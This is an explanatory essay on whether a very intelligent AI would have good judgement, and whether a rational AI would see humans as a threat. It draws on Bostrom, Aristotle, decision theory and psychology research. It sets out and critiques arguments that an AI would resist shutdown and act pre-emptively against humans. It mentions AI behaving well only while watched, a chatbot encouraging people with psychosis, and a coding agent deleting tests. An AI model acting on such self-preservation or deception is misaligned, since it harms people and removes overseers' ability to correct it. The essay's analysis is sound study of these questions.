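# Does intelligence bring good judgement, and would a rational AI see humanity as a threat?

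## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Researchers, philosophers and journalists have argued for decades about what a machine far more intelligent than any human would do. Two arguments keep coming up, often from people who haven't read the technical literature. One is that a very intelligent machine would have good judgement, so it could tell what matters, would see that human lives matter, and would treat people well. The other is that a perfectly rational machine would notice that billions of emotional, unpredictable humans can switch it off, conclude that they endanger it, and act against them.

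The hopeful argument is that intelligence makes a machine safe, and the fearful one is that rationality makes it dangerous. They start from nearly the same property and reach opposite conclusions, so they cannot both be right about the same machine. Both could be wrong, since a machine might have poor judgement about what matters and still have no reason to attack anyone.

### The hope and the fear

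"The smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is," the AI researcher Craig Kaplan told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in late 2026. Kaplan did his doctoral research with the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon. When Shapira asked about a killing machine much smarter than humans, Kaplan replied that it would be smart enough to realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose, much as people who see a nice flower do not wipe out all flowers just because they can. He still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

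The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh offered a more tentative version in *Arab News* in October 2026. Rafizadeh wrote that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest, so it is at least plausible that a far greater intelligence would find cruelty and domination self-defeating. Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise research on human-level AI as a field, is more guarded still. He told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that a superintelligence could well end up with compassionate values even from a nasty start, but that he had tried and not quite managed to convince himself of this.

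The fearful view starts from a claim by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it "needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". This gives the AI an interest in surviving but does not yet make humans a threat. The Slovak blogger Sečkár adds that step in *Bude nás AI nenávidieť, alebo nás iba nechá zomrieť hladom?* ("Will AI hate us, or will it just let us starve?"), where he points out that people do not fully control their own aggression or fear. An AI with goals of its own could judge that unpredictable humans with the power to interfere put those goals at risk, and could act before any harm came to it, without any motive of revenge or lust for power.

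The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds a more general form of this view. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. It warns that a system is liable to treat anything that could interfere with its goal as a threat. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* quotes this warning and disputes it.

Critics dispute each step. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources to make sure nobody gets in the way, and that the fear depends on a mistaken picture of how intelligence works. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, traces the image of rebellious machines to a habit of attributing human emotions to them, but allows that an unfeeling system that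 rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, grants nearly all of the argument, including that the machine comes to regard humans as a threat, but asks why it would exterminate them when such a clever machine would have so many other options.

Written out in steps, the hopeful argument goes like this:

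1. A superintelligent machine would be extremely intelligent.
2. Extreme intelligence brings the ability to tell what matters.
3. Human lives matter, so the machine would be able to tell that they do.
4. Whoever can tell that something matters will care about it and act accordingly.
5. So the machine would treat human lives with care.

And the fearful one:

1. A rational agent protects its ability to reach its goals.
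2. Humans can interfere with that ability, and their emotions make it hard to predict when they will.
3. So a rational machine would count humans as a threat.
4. A rational agent removes threats.
5. So the machine would act against humans.

Much depends on what "intelligent", "rational" and "goal" mean in these steps, and people on both sides use the words loosely.

### Agents and their goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, and so is a chess program that picks the moves most likely to win. An agent doesn't need feelings or consciousness, and saying that it "wants" an outcome means only that it chooses its actions to bring that outcome about. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark asked ChatGPT why it wanted to keep him talking. It replied that "want"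 was a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational hooks. For the two questions here, such pressure counts as wanting if it steers what the system does.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality*, part of the online companion to a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the difference with two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because she enjoys the work. An observer might watch both for weeks and see no difference, but if each were given a table, only the neighbour who needed one would stop doing carpentry.

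Human final goals usually include familiar things, such as staying alive and the welfare of one's children. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine's final goals need not include them. He imagines AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggests that such goals would be easier to build in than human ones, because human values are much more complicated.

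### Two senses of "intelligent"

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and this report uses the word in that sense unless it states a wider one. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow because he wants a term that helps to predict what a powerful system would do, whether or not anyone would approve of its aims. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers call a person irrational for having senseless preferences, however skilfully that person pursues them. On Bostrom's definition, an AI that turned all the metal on Earth into paperclips, outwitting everyone who tried to stop it, would be very intelligent.

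Most people would hesitate to say so, because in everyday speech "intelligent" often includes good sense. The AI Philosopher, in *AI May Know Everything But Should We Trust Its Advice?*, separates the two with the film *Limitless*. Its hero takes a pill that gives him a four-digit IQ, finishes his novel in days, turns a loan shark's money into a fortune, and then puts off repaying the loan shark until the man comes after him. The AI Philosopher concludes that he is smart but not wise. But the example doesn't separate the two cleanly. Someone who wants to stay alive and rich has planned badly if he fails to foresee what an unpaid gangster will do, and bad planning is a lack of intelligence even in Bostrom's narrow sense. Skill at planning does not obviously help him judge whether a fortune was worth chasing, though.

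Judgement is the ability to tell what matters in a situation and to weigh it properly. It includes seeing what an action will lead to, which is part of means-ends skill, and seeing which results are worth caring about. Someone who says that a very intelligent machine would have good judgement could mean either of these or both.

Rafizadeh acknowledges that the definition of intelligence behind the remark about kind people is not the one society usually uses. If being intelligent partly means being averse to needless suffering, then the most intelligent people are kind by definition, and we could infer nothing from this about a machine whose builders had selected it for skill at planning. If kindness merely tends to accompany skill at planning in people, the claim is empirical, and whether the pattern would also hold in machines is a further question.

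Intelligence also differs from power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Presidents are powerful mainly because many people recognise their authority and cooperate with them. Physicists may well reason better, but they have less power. Getting one's way depends on resources, allies and legal authority as well as skill at finding means.

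Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* divides the reasons why AI might not kill everyone into two kinds. AIs might be unable to do it, or they might be able to but choose not to because they care about people. The essay suggests that readers who feel reassured should ask themselves whether they are counting on AI being weak or on its being virtuous. The hope that intelligence brings good judgement is a hope that AI will be virtuous, and it is meant to hold however powerful AI becomes.

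### Expected utility

In economics and decision theory, "rational" has a fairly exact meaning. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivery robot gives a utility of 100 to a parcel that arrives on time, 60 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that gets lost. On the fast road the parcel has a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of getting lost, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. On the slow road it is equally likely to arrive on time or late, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. The robot takes the fast road. If it instead gives a lost parcel a utility of −200, the expected utility of the fast road falls to 70 and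 the robot takes the slow one. Its choice changes because its utilities have changed, even though its beliefs about the roads and its method of choosing are the same.

### Superintelligence and instrumental convergence

Rafizadeh quotes Bostrom's standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Under either definition, a system that can solve such a problem is not a superintelligence if it excels only at mathematics. Both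 definitions cover only ability, not what a superintelligence would want.

The AI Philosopher reports that on 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that United States documents would refer to artificial intelligence in general as "superintelligence". That usage would include an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Both questions concern the word's older meaning.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unaltered and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom compares it to filing a tax return. People with all sorts of aims file one without any inner urge to, because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most of those aims.

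Hinton's remark about survival applies this claim, so the fearful argument depends heavily on it. The hopeful argument conflicts with another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its final goals could be.

### Understanding, sharing and acting on human values

People who discuss whether a machine would be good often move between three claims without noticing. The first is that the machine would understand human values, meaning it could predict what people would call kind or cruel and explain why. The second is that it would share those values, so that human welfare would be among its final goals. The third is that it would act on them even when it could lose something by doing so.

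An agent can understand someone's values without sharing them. A competent swindler knows what the victim hopes for and whom the victim trusts, and uses that knowledge to take the victim's savings. *If Anyone Builds It* argues more generally that agents need not value kindness merely because they are intelligent enough to understand it. Understanding is the easiest of the three to attribute to today's systems. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that developers first train their models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models have to grasp what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty" very early. The essay allows that a system could know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but suggests that early understanding might affect the motives it ends up with. That is a claim about how AI develops, and it needs its own evidence.

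There is also a gap between professing a value and acting on it. If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* describes how ChatGPT would say that nobody should egg on a person with psychosis, and would then egg such people on. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, but its conduct doesn't show whether it had no concern for those users or had some concern that was outweighed by a stronger tendency, perhaps to agree with whoever is typing.

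Good conduct is ambiguous too. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. As long as honesty stays profitable, he treats them just as a shopkeeper who cared about fairness would. An AI could likewise treat people well because its developers are watching, or because it still needs human help, and during that time it would behave much like an AI that cared about them.

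The hopeful argument depends on all three claims. Kaplan replies to Shapira that the machine would be "smart enough to realize" that killing everybody is a bad purpose. This is a claim about understanding, and his conclusion about how the machine would act follows only if it also shares the values it understands. The fearful argument also depends on understanding, because the machine must know people well enough to foresee that they might switch it off. But it assumes that the machine does not share their values, or gives them little weight. A machine that cared a great deal about human lives could foresee this just as easily and would still have a strong reason not to harm people.

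## Intelligence, cleverness and good judgement in people

Rafizadeh's remark that the most intelligent people tend to be the kindest comes from experience of people, the only beings in whom anyone has studied the link between intelligence and judgement for long. Philosophers have argued about this link since antiquity, and psychologists have measured parts of it for several decades.

A doctor treating a ninety-year-old patient needs knowledge of the drugs and their side effects. She needs intelligence to work out which disease would explain the symptoms and what each treatment would probably do. She also needs judgement to see that this patient would rather spend the summer at home than gain four months in hospital, and to give that preference its proper weight. People usually reserve the word "wisdom" for judgement on a larger scale, about which aims are worth having and what makes a whole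 life go well.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle drew most of these distinctions in the *Nicomachean Ethics* around 350 BC. He argues that knowing general truths is not enough for acting well, because action concerns particular cases. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. For the same reason, he says, a boy can become a mathematician but cannot yet have practical wisdom, which takes years of experience.

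Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He praises it when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Cleverness in this sense is very close to intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. Practical wisdom is the capacity to reason truly, and to act, with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. Cleverness is necessary for practical wisdom but does not produce it. A clever but bad man may calculate correctly and get what he wanted, but what he gets will be a great evil.

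Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because all reasoning about what to do starts from some view of what is best, and vice corrupts that view. A cruel man starts from a false view of what is worth pursuing, so careful reasoning only makes him better at being cruel. If Aristotle is right, intelligence is only part of good judgement, and a very intelligent machine would still have to get a good aim from somewhere else.

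He also ties practical wisdom to the kind of creature that has it. He points out that what is healthy or good differs for humans and fishes, and that people call some animals practically wise because they show foresight about their own lives. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because a machine with a good of its own could have excellent practical wisdom about that good, and human lives might play no part in it.

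Aristotle holds that practical wisdom brings all the virtues with it, so nobody could be wise about justice and also a coward. Most of us can think of an apparent counterexample, such as a scrupulously fair magistrate who is a bully at home. Aristotle replies that such people have only natural virtues, the dispositions that even children and animals are born with, and lack virtue in the strict sense. This reply saves the doctrine, but it makes strict virtue, and therefore practical wisdom, very rare. It seems safer to claim only that what people want affects what they notice and how much weight they give it.

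### Reckoning and judgment

In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction for machines, between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which computers already have. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by Mitchell, quotes the book's definition of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" Smith means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. A system with judgment has to tell right from wrong, and the difference has to matter to it. Smith wrote that most computer systems "don't give a damn", meaning that nothing matters to them.

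Smith thought that no approach to AI had begun to address how to build judgment, and Mitchell believes this is still true. She counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and the prediction of protein structures as reckoning. On that view, no mathematical result, however impressive, would be evidence of judgment. What would count as evidence is less clear, because an outsider sees only conduct, and an indifferent system might behave like a committed one.

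Pamuk (2023) objects in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* that Smith's conception is highly idealised. It may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but it gives less guidance than he suggests on when to use AI. Tired doctors and partisan judges also fall short of it, and we still have to choose between them and a machine.

Aristotle and Smith both treat good aims or real concern as part of judgement. If we adopt their usage, a machine with good judgement would care about what matters, but it is much harder to show that extreme intelligence would bring such judgement. If judgement is only the ability to tell what matters, intelligence may well bring more of it, but we would still have to show that the machine would care. Someone who argues that intelligence brings judgement in this weaker sense, and then that judgement in Aristotle and Smith's sense brings kindness,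 has changed the meaning of the word halfway through the argument.

Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who held that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". If she were right, the fearful argument would fail too. But a chess program can win without caring about winning in Smith's sense.

### What IQ tests leave out

The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, as he explains in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. By rationality he means acting suitably for one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that IQ tests measure neither of these directly.

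One of their examples concerns a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, answer that the ball costs 10 pence. The right answer is 5 pence, and anyone who stops to check can find it. In another example, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The most common answer is that someone who tests positive is 95% likely to be infected. In fact, among 1,000 people the test would flag the one infected person and about 50 healthy ones, so the chance is about 2%.

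Stanovich and West report that scores on problems of this general type, which cover probability and scientific reasoning, correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means that one score does not help to predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, about a quarter of people with an IQ of 130 would still be below average at rational thinking. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability at all.

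Other researchers have found a much closer link. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people on reasoning about probability and evidence, and on general ability. They estimated the common factor behind each set of tests, which removes much of the measurement error, and found that the two factors correlated at 0.54. With that correlation, only about one person in ten with an IQ of 130 would be below average at rational thinking. A post on an IQ-test company's forum, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, describes a twin study by Timothy Bates that places rationality under general ability, though the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

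Part of the disagreement probably comes from who took the tests. Stanovich and West relied heavily on university students, whose scores fall in a narrow range, and a narrow range lowers correlations. If intelligence and another trait correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they will correlate at about 0.28 in a sample with half the usual spread of intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues recruited people with a wide range of ability. Stanovich and West reply that, even after correcting for the narrow range, a person's intelligence and rationality can still differ substantially.

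All these tests take a person's goals as given. They measure whether someone sees what is true and what will work, which is part of judgement, but not whether they can tell which results are worth caring about.

### Bias towards one's own side

People also tend to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe or want, which psychologists call myside bias. In one American experiment, some participants read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Participants above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

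Intelligence does help when the instructions tell people to set their opinions aside, but nobody gives such instructions in ordinary life. This fits a distinction Burgoyne and colleagues cite between what people can do and what they are inclined to do. An intelligent person may be able to examine a cherished belief but not think of doing so.

In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) describe myside bias as an outlier because almost every other bias they studied decreases as intelligence increases. Even people who describe themselves as open-minded show no less of it. They attribute this to the bias being about convictions. You would readily accept that roses on another planet are always brown, but you would argue if you heard that people there regard the left-handed as morally inferior. Myside bias is strongest in beliefs of the second kind, which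 express our values, so intelligence seems to help least with some of the questions where judgement about what matters is most important. They add that the bias may not always be irrational, because it can be reasonable to judge new evidence by what one already has good grounds to believe.

Some psychologists have proposed that good reasoners use their skill to defend their politics more effectively. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *Mind over bias* (2026) with 504 people in Britain who rated news messages. People who reflected more before answering were, if anything, slightly less partisan on political topics. Dolan reports in *High fluid intelligence boosts ability to accept corrected misinformation* (2024) that people who were better at general reasoning changed their attitudes more after someone corrected a false claim. Corrections usually concern facts, where intelligence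 ought to help most.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot. Stanovich told Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* that high intelligence did not reduce it in his group's research. Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested 1,057 Americans and Canadians in two experiments for *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). In both, people with higher cognitive ability had a slightly larger blind spot, with a correlation of 0.20. An earlier study had found either no link or a slightly negative one.

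Being less biased did not account for the able participants' larger blind spots in the second experiment, although they did show less of three of the six biases that Mandel and colleagues measured. Mandel and colleagues favour the explanation that participants learn from the materials that people in general have a bias, so they attribute it to the average person, while nothing in the materials implies that they have it themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence that clever people lack self-knowledge.

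### Wise reasoning and moral conduct

The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies wisdom more directly, by asking people to reason about social conflicts and scoring whether they admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other viewpoints, expect circumstances to change and look for compromise. In a random sample of Americans, Grossmann and colleagues found that people who reasoned this way were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships. Intelligence had no such link with well-being. Grossmann and Ethan Kross also found that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own, so how wisely a person reasons can change even when their intelligence does not.

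Humility about one's own knowledge may also reduce myside bias. In *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, Dolan (2022) reports research by the psychologist Shauna Bowes in which people with more intellectual humility showed less myside bias about politics.

Research on how people treat one another gives more support to the hopeful argument. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had groups of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in the short run by cheating but both do better over time if they cooperate. Groups with higher intelligence scores came to cooperate much more. Criminologists have also repeatedly found that people with lower scores are more likely to have criminal convictions. Poverty and poor schooling may explain part of this, and clever offenders may escape conviction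 more often. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite a finding that poor decision-making skills predict delinquency in adolescents.

These results fit two explanations. Intelligent people may care more about others, or they may see more clearly that cheating and crime will hurt them later. A perfectly selfish player with enough foresight also cooperates in a repeated game but, like Kant's shopkeeper, is honest only as long as honesty benefits them. The economists found that intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss, which suggests that foresight explains much of it.

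Surveys of moral attitudes, if anything, link higher intelligence with weaker moral concerns. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes two British studies, of 463 and 857 adults, in which people with higher cognitive scores endorsed moral concerns less strongly on a questionnaire. The questionnaire measured only attitudes, so these people may behave just as well as anyone else.

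Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points to the lives of famous scientists. Darwin was humane and Newton was vindictive. Ted Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician who posted bombs to people, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme, which experimented on prisoners. These examples show that high intelligence, at human levels, does not guarantee good values, though a hand-picked list can't show how many highly intelligent people lack them.

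### Why the human evidence doesn't settle the matter

More intelligent people tend to reason somewhat better and commit somewhat less crime, but they are barely any fairer towards opposing views. The positive correlations don't show that intelligence necessarily brings good judgement, or that the link would become overwhelming in a superintelligence, as a defender of the hopeful argument could claim. Humans share motives that evolution gave them, including attachment to their children, sympathy, shame and a need for other people's approval, and emotion plays a part in nearly all their choices. A more intelligent person is better at serving motives that already include some concern for others. A machine might start with quite different motives, and more intelligence would then help it to serve those.

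The weak correlations also do not refute a necessary link. About 99.7% of people have IQs between 55 and 145, and that range may be tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Some abilities appear only above a threshold. For example, children below a certain age cannot grasp that another person holds a false belief, and a study of two-year-olds alone would find no sign that they were about to learn this. Perhaps there is a level of intelligence, above Kaczynski's and Ishii's, at which nobody could fail to see what matters. But the link could also weaken at higher levels, because an agent powerful enough not to need other people would lose many of the self-interested reasons for treating them well.

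The human evidence is more useful against careless versions of both positions than against careful ones. It shows that intelligence and good judgement are related in people, but that intelligence does not always bring good judgement. How far this applies to a machine depends on how closely its motives resemble human ones.

### Is wisdom just more intelligence?

A defender of the hopeful argument could set the human data aside and argue that wisdom is just what intelligence becomes with enough data and computing power. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a truly intelligent agent looks further ahead, considers everyone its actions affect and avoids losses it cannot undo, because all of these bear on whether it will reach its goals, so wisdom needs no separate explanation. Chang grants that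 smarter systems do these things better on average, but rejects the thesis.

Chang's main reply is that intelligence means working within a given goal, whereas wisdom means asking whether that goal is worth pursuing. Bostrom's paperclip-making AI never asks this, and more optimisation would not give it any authority to question the goal. This holds if the goal is fixed and "intelligence" is meant narrowly. But people who think that wisdom comes with intelligence usually mean general intelligence in a wide sense that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They would deny that a sufficiently intelligent agent's goal would stay fixed. Chang's definition rules out their view without arguing against it.

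Chang's appeal to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has the same problem. Chang argues that intelligence does not imply wisdom, because if it did, the thesis would be false, and the thesis is true. The reasoning is valid, but anyone who believes that intelligence implies wisdom already rejects the thesis, so it needs independent support before it can count against their view.

Chang also gives two examples of behaviour that is intelligent but, in Chang's view, unwise. A patient with back pain takes painkillers, which remove the warning while the injury gets worse. A coding agent told to clean up a repository, the store of files for a software project, deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. But the patient wants a healthy back and has failed to foresee what the pills will lead to, which is a failure of intelligence even in the narrow sense. The coding agent may have misunderstood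 what its user wanted, or it may have understood and been indifferent. Only indifference would support Chang's case, and the example does not show which it was. Chang also observes that flattery and invented facts persist in much more capable language models. This is a different kind of evidence, and tests are needed to establish whether judgement in AI systems has improved with capability.

The intelligence-completeness thesis has a gap that does not depend on Chang's definitions. Under the thesis, an intelligent agent would take account of the people its actions affect because they can help or hinder it. A general planning a siege thinks hard about how much food the townspeople have and how long they will hold out. More intelligence would improve his estimate of when they will starve but, by the thesis's reasoning, would not give him any reason to care that they starve.

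## What rationality settles about priorities and what it leaves open

The general who doesn't care whether the townspeople starve can correctly rank every use of his troops by how much it hastens the surrender. His priorities are then excellent for achieving his goal but morally terrible. When people expect a perfectly rational machine to have the right priorities, it is often unclear which standard they mean.

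To set priorities, an agent has to order the means to a given end, keep its ends consistent with each other, and decide which ends deserve weight. Rationality in the decision theorist's sense almost completely settles how to order the means, and it limits how inconsistent the ends can be. Philosophers have long disputed whether it also limits the weight an agent gives each end.

### Ordering means to an end

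Suppose the general wants the town to surrender before winter and has only enough men for one project. His scouts think damming the river would give him a 70% chance and building a siege tower a 40% chance, so he should dam the river. If he learns of a well inside the walls, and the dam's chance of working falls to 20%, he should build the tower. Anyone with the same goal and the same evidence ought to agree with him, whatever they think of the siege.

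More intelligence clearly helps with setting priorities. A better planner estimates the chances of success more accurately, thinks of projects nobody had considered, and notices sooner when a job that looks urgent will achieve little. In this sense, a superintelligent machine would be superb at setting priorities.

### Keeping ends consistent

Most agents want more than one thing, so they have to compare things of different kinds. The best-known requirement on such comparisons is transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences run in a circle, and for every option there is another it prefers.

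The usual argument against such circular preferences is that someone could use them to drain the agent of money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because the grander title is worth more to her than an extra $500. But she prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 is enough to outweigh the difference in title.

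She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She preferred each swap to refusing it, but she now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

An obvious objection is that she could see this coming and refuse to trade. Dougherty calls this the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, and Gustafsson accepts that it works against this version of the argument. If she knows the dean's whole plan, she can reason backwards from the end. She would accept the third swap, from B to A, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so she swaps once and stops. She has then paid $20 for a contract that she prefers and could not have had for free.

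Gustafsson's answer is to have the dean ask for money at the start. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If she declines, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she declines that too, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A less $20, and she prefers A even at that price. This time foresight leads her to pay $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept for nothing by declining three times.

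She could decide in advance to decline all three offers and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes she will still prefer C to A, so sticking to the plan means acting against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she escapes only by giving up her circular preferences, which rather supports the claim that they were irrational.

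Another way out is for her to care about keeping to her plans as well as about the contracts. Then "C after breaking my plan" is a different outcome from plain C, and her preferences may not run in a circle. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone. He acknowledges that this view departs from a purely formal decision theory, which puts no restrictions on what anyone may prefer.

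This concession is significant because if an agent may care about anything, including how it reached an outcome, we can redescribe almost any series of choices as consistent. We can show that an agent is inconsistent only after deciding which differences it may reasonably care about, and that is partly a question about which ends deserve weight.

Absolute priorities are a similar case. Gustafsson describes someone who would like two candy bars rather than one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Standard expected utility theory rules this out, since if death has a finite disutility, some risk of it must be small enough to be worth taking. Gustafsson's argument against such a preference is only "almost" a money pump, because the person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk but would get a little safety in return. He is less certain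 that this is irrational. So decision theorists discourage the kind of preference that would make a machine put human life before everything else at any odds, but they have not shown it to be foolish.

### Paperclips and lives

An agent can meet every requirement of consistency and still want almost anything. Suppose two agents each have an hour to spend and agree on all the facts. An hour spent repairing a machine has a 90% chance of yielding 100 paperclips, and an hour spent warning people about a flood has a 50% chance of saving 20 lives. On average, the repair produces 90 paperclips and the warning saves 10 lives.

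One agent, Clip, values a paperclip at 1 and a life at 0. It scores the repair at 90 and the warning at 0, so it makes the repair. The other, Guard, values a paperclip at 0.001 and a life at 1. It scores the repair at 0.09 and the warning at 10, so it gives the warning. Both have transitive preferences and maximise expected utility, so the dean could not make money out of either of them.

Better evidence about the flood would not give Guard and Clip the same priorities. Guard would switch to the repair if the chance that the warning works fell below 0.45%, because the warning would then save fewer than 0.09 lives on average. Clip would make the repair even if the warning were certain to save all 20 people. An agent needs to value a life at only slightly more than nine paperclips to prefer the warning, but Clip can get the probabilities and the arithmetic right without valuing a life that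 much.

Clip might still give the warning because doing so serves its own goal, just as Kant's shopkeeper is honest because honesty is good for business. If each survivor would later make 50 paperclips, the ten expected survivors would be worth 500 paperclips to Clip, and it would put the warning first.

### Whether an end can be irrational

Many people will feel that Clip has made some kind of mistake, and some philosophers think that an agent can be irrational simply because of what it wants. Derek Parfit's best-known example, which Bostrom quotes, is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he minds pain as much as anyone does when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and no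 further reason for his attitude.

*examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post on Parfit's case, suggests that this preference is flawed, and not just odd, because it is arbitrary. The man treats like cases differently, since pain on a Tuesday is just like pain on a Wednesday, which he does care about. The same complaint applies to Parfit's other example, an altruist who cares about people's welfare only if they are within a mile.

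Followers of David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, deny that either man is irrational. On their view, the man can learn through reason that an operation will hurt, but whether he minds depends on his desires, which can't be true or false. The philosopher Sharon Street, who defends a view of this sort, argues that this man looks less irrational when we imagine him in detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

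The case depends on how the man feels when Tuesday arrives. In Parfit's version, he starts to mind the pain at midnight, so his Monday self schedules an operation for Tuesday that his Tuesday self will try to cancel. A surgeon could charge him on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday, then charge him again on Tuesday to move it to another day. This looks like a conflict between two sets of preferences, which Humeans can recognise as a problem. Street also considers a man who doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesday, like a monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. Perhaps this man feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't suffer from it, in which case Tuesday is a sensible day for his operation.

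Chappell replies that the calm man isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and is only avoiding suffering in an unusual way. To test this, Chappell has the man choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he mistakes for a Wednesday, so that he can't stay calm. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, his preference seems as irrational as it did at first.

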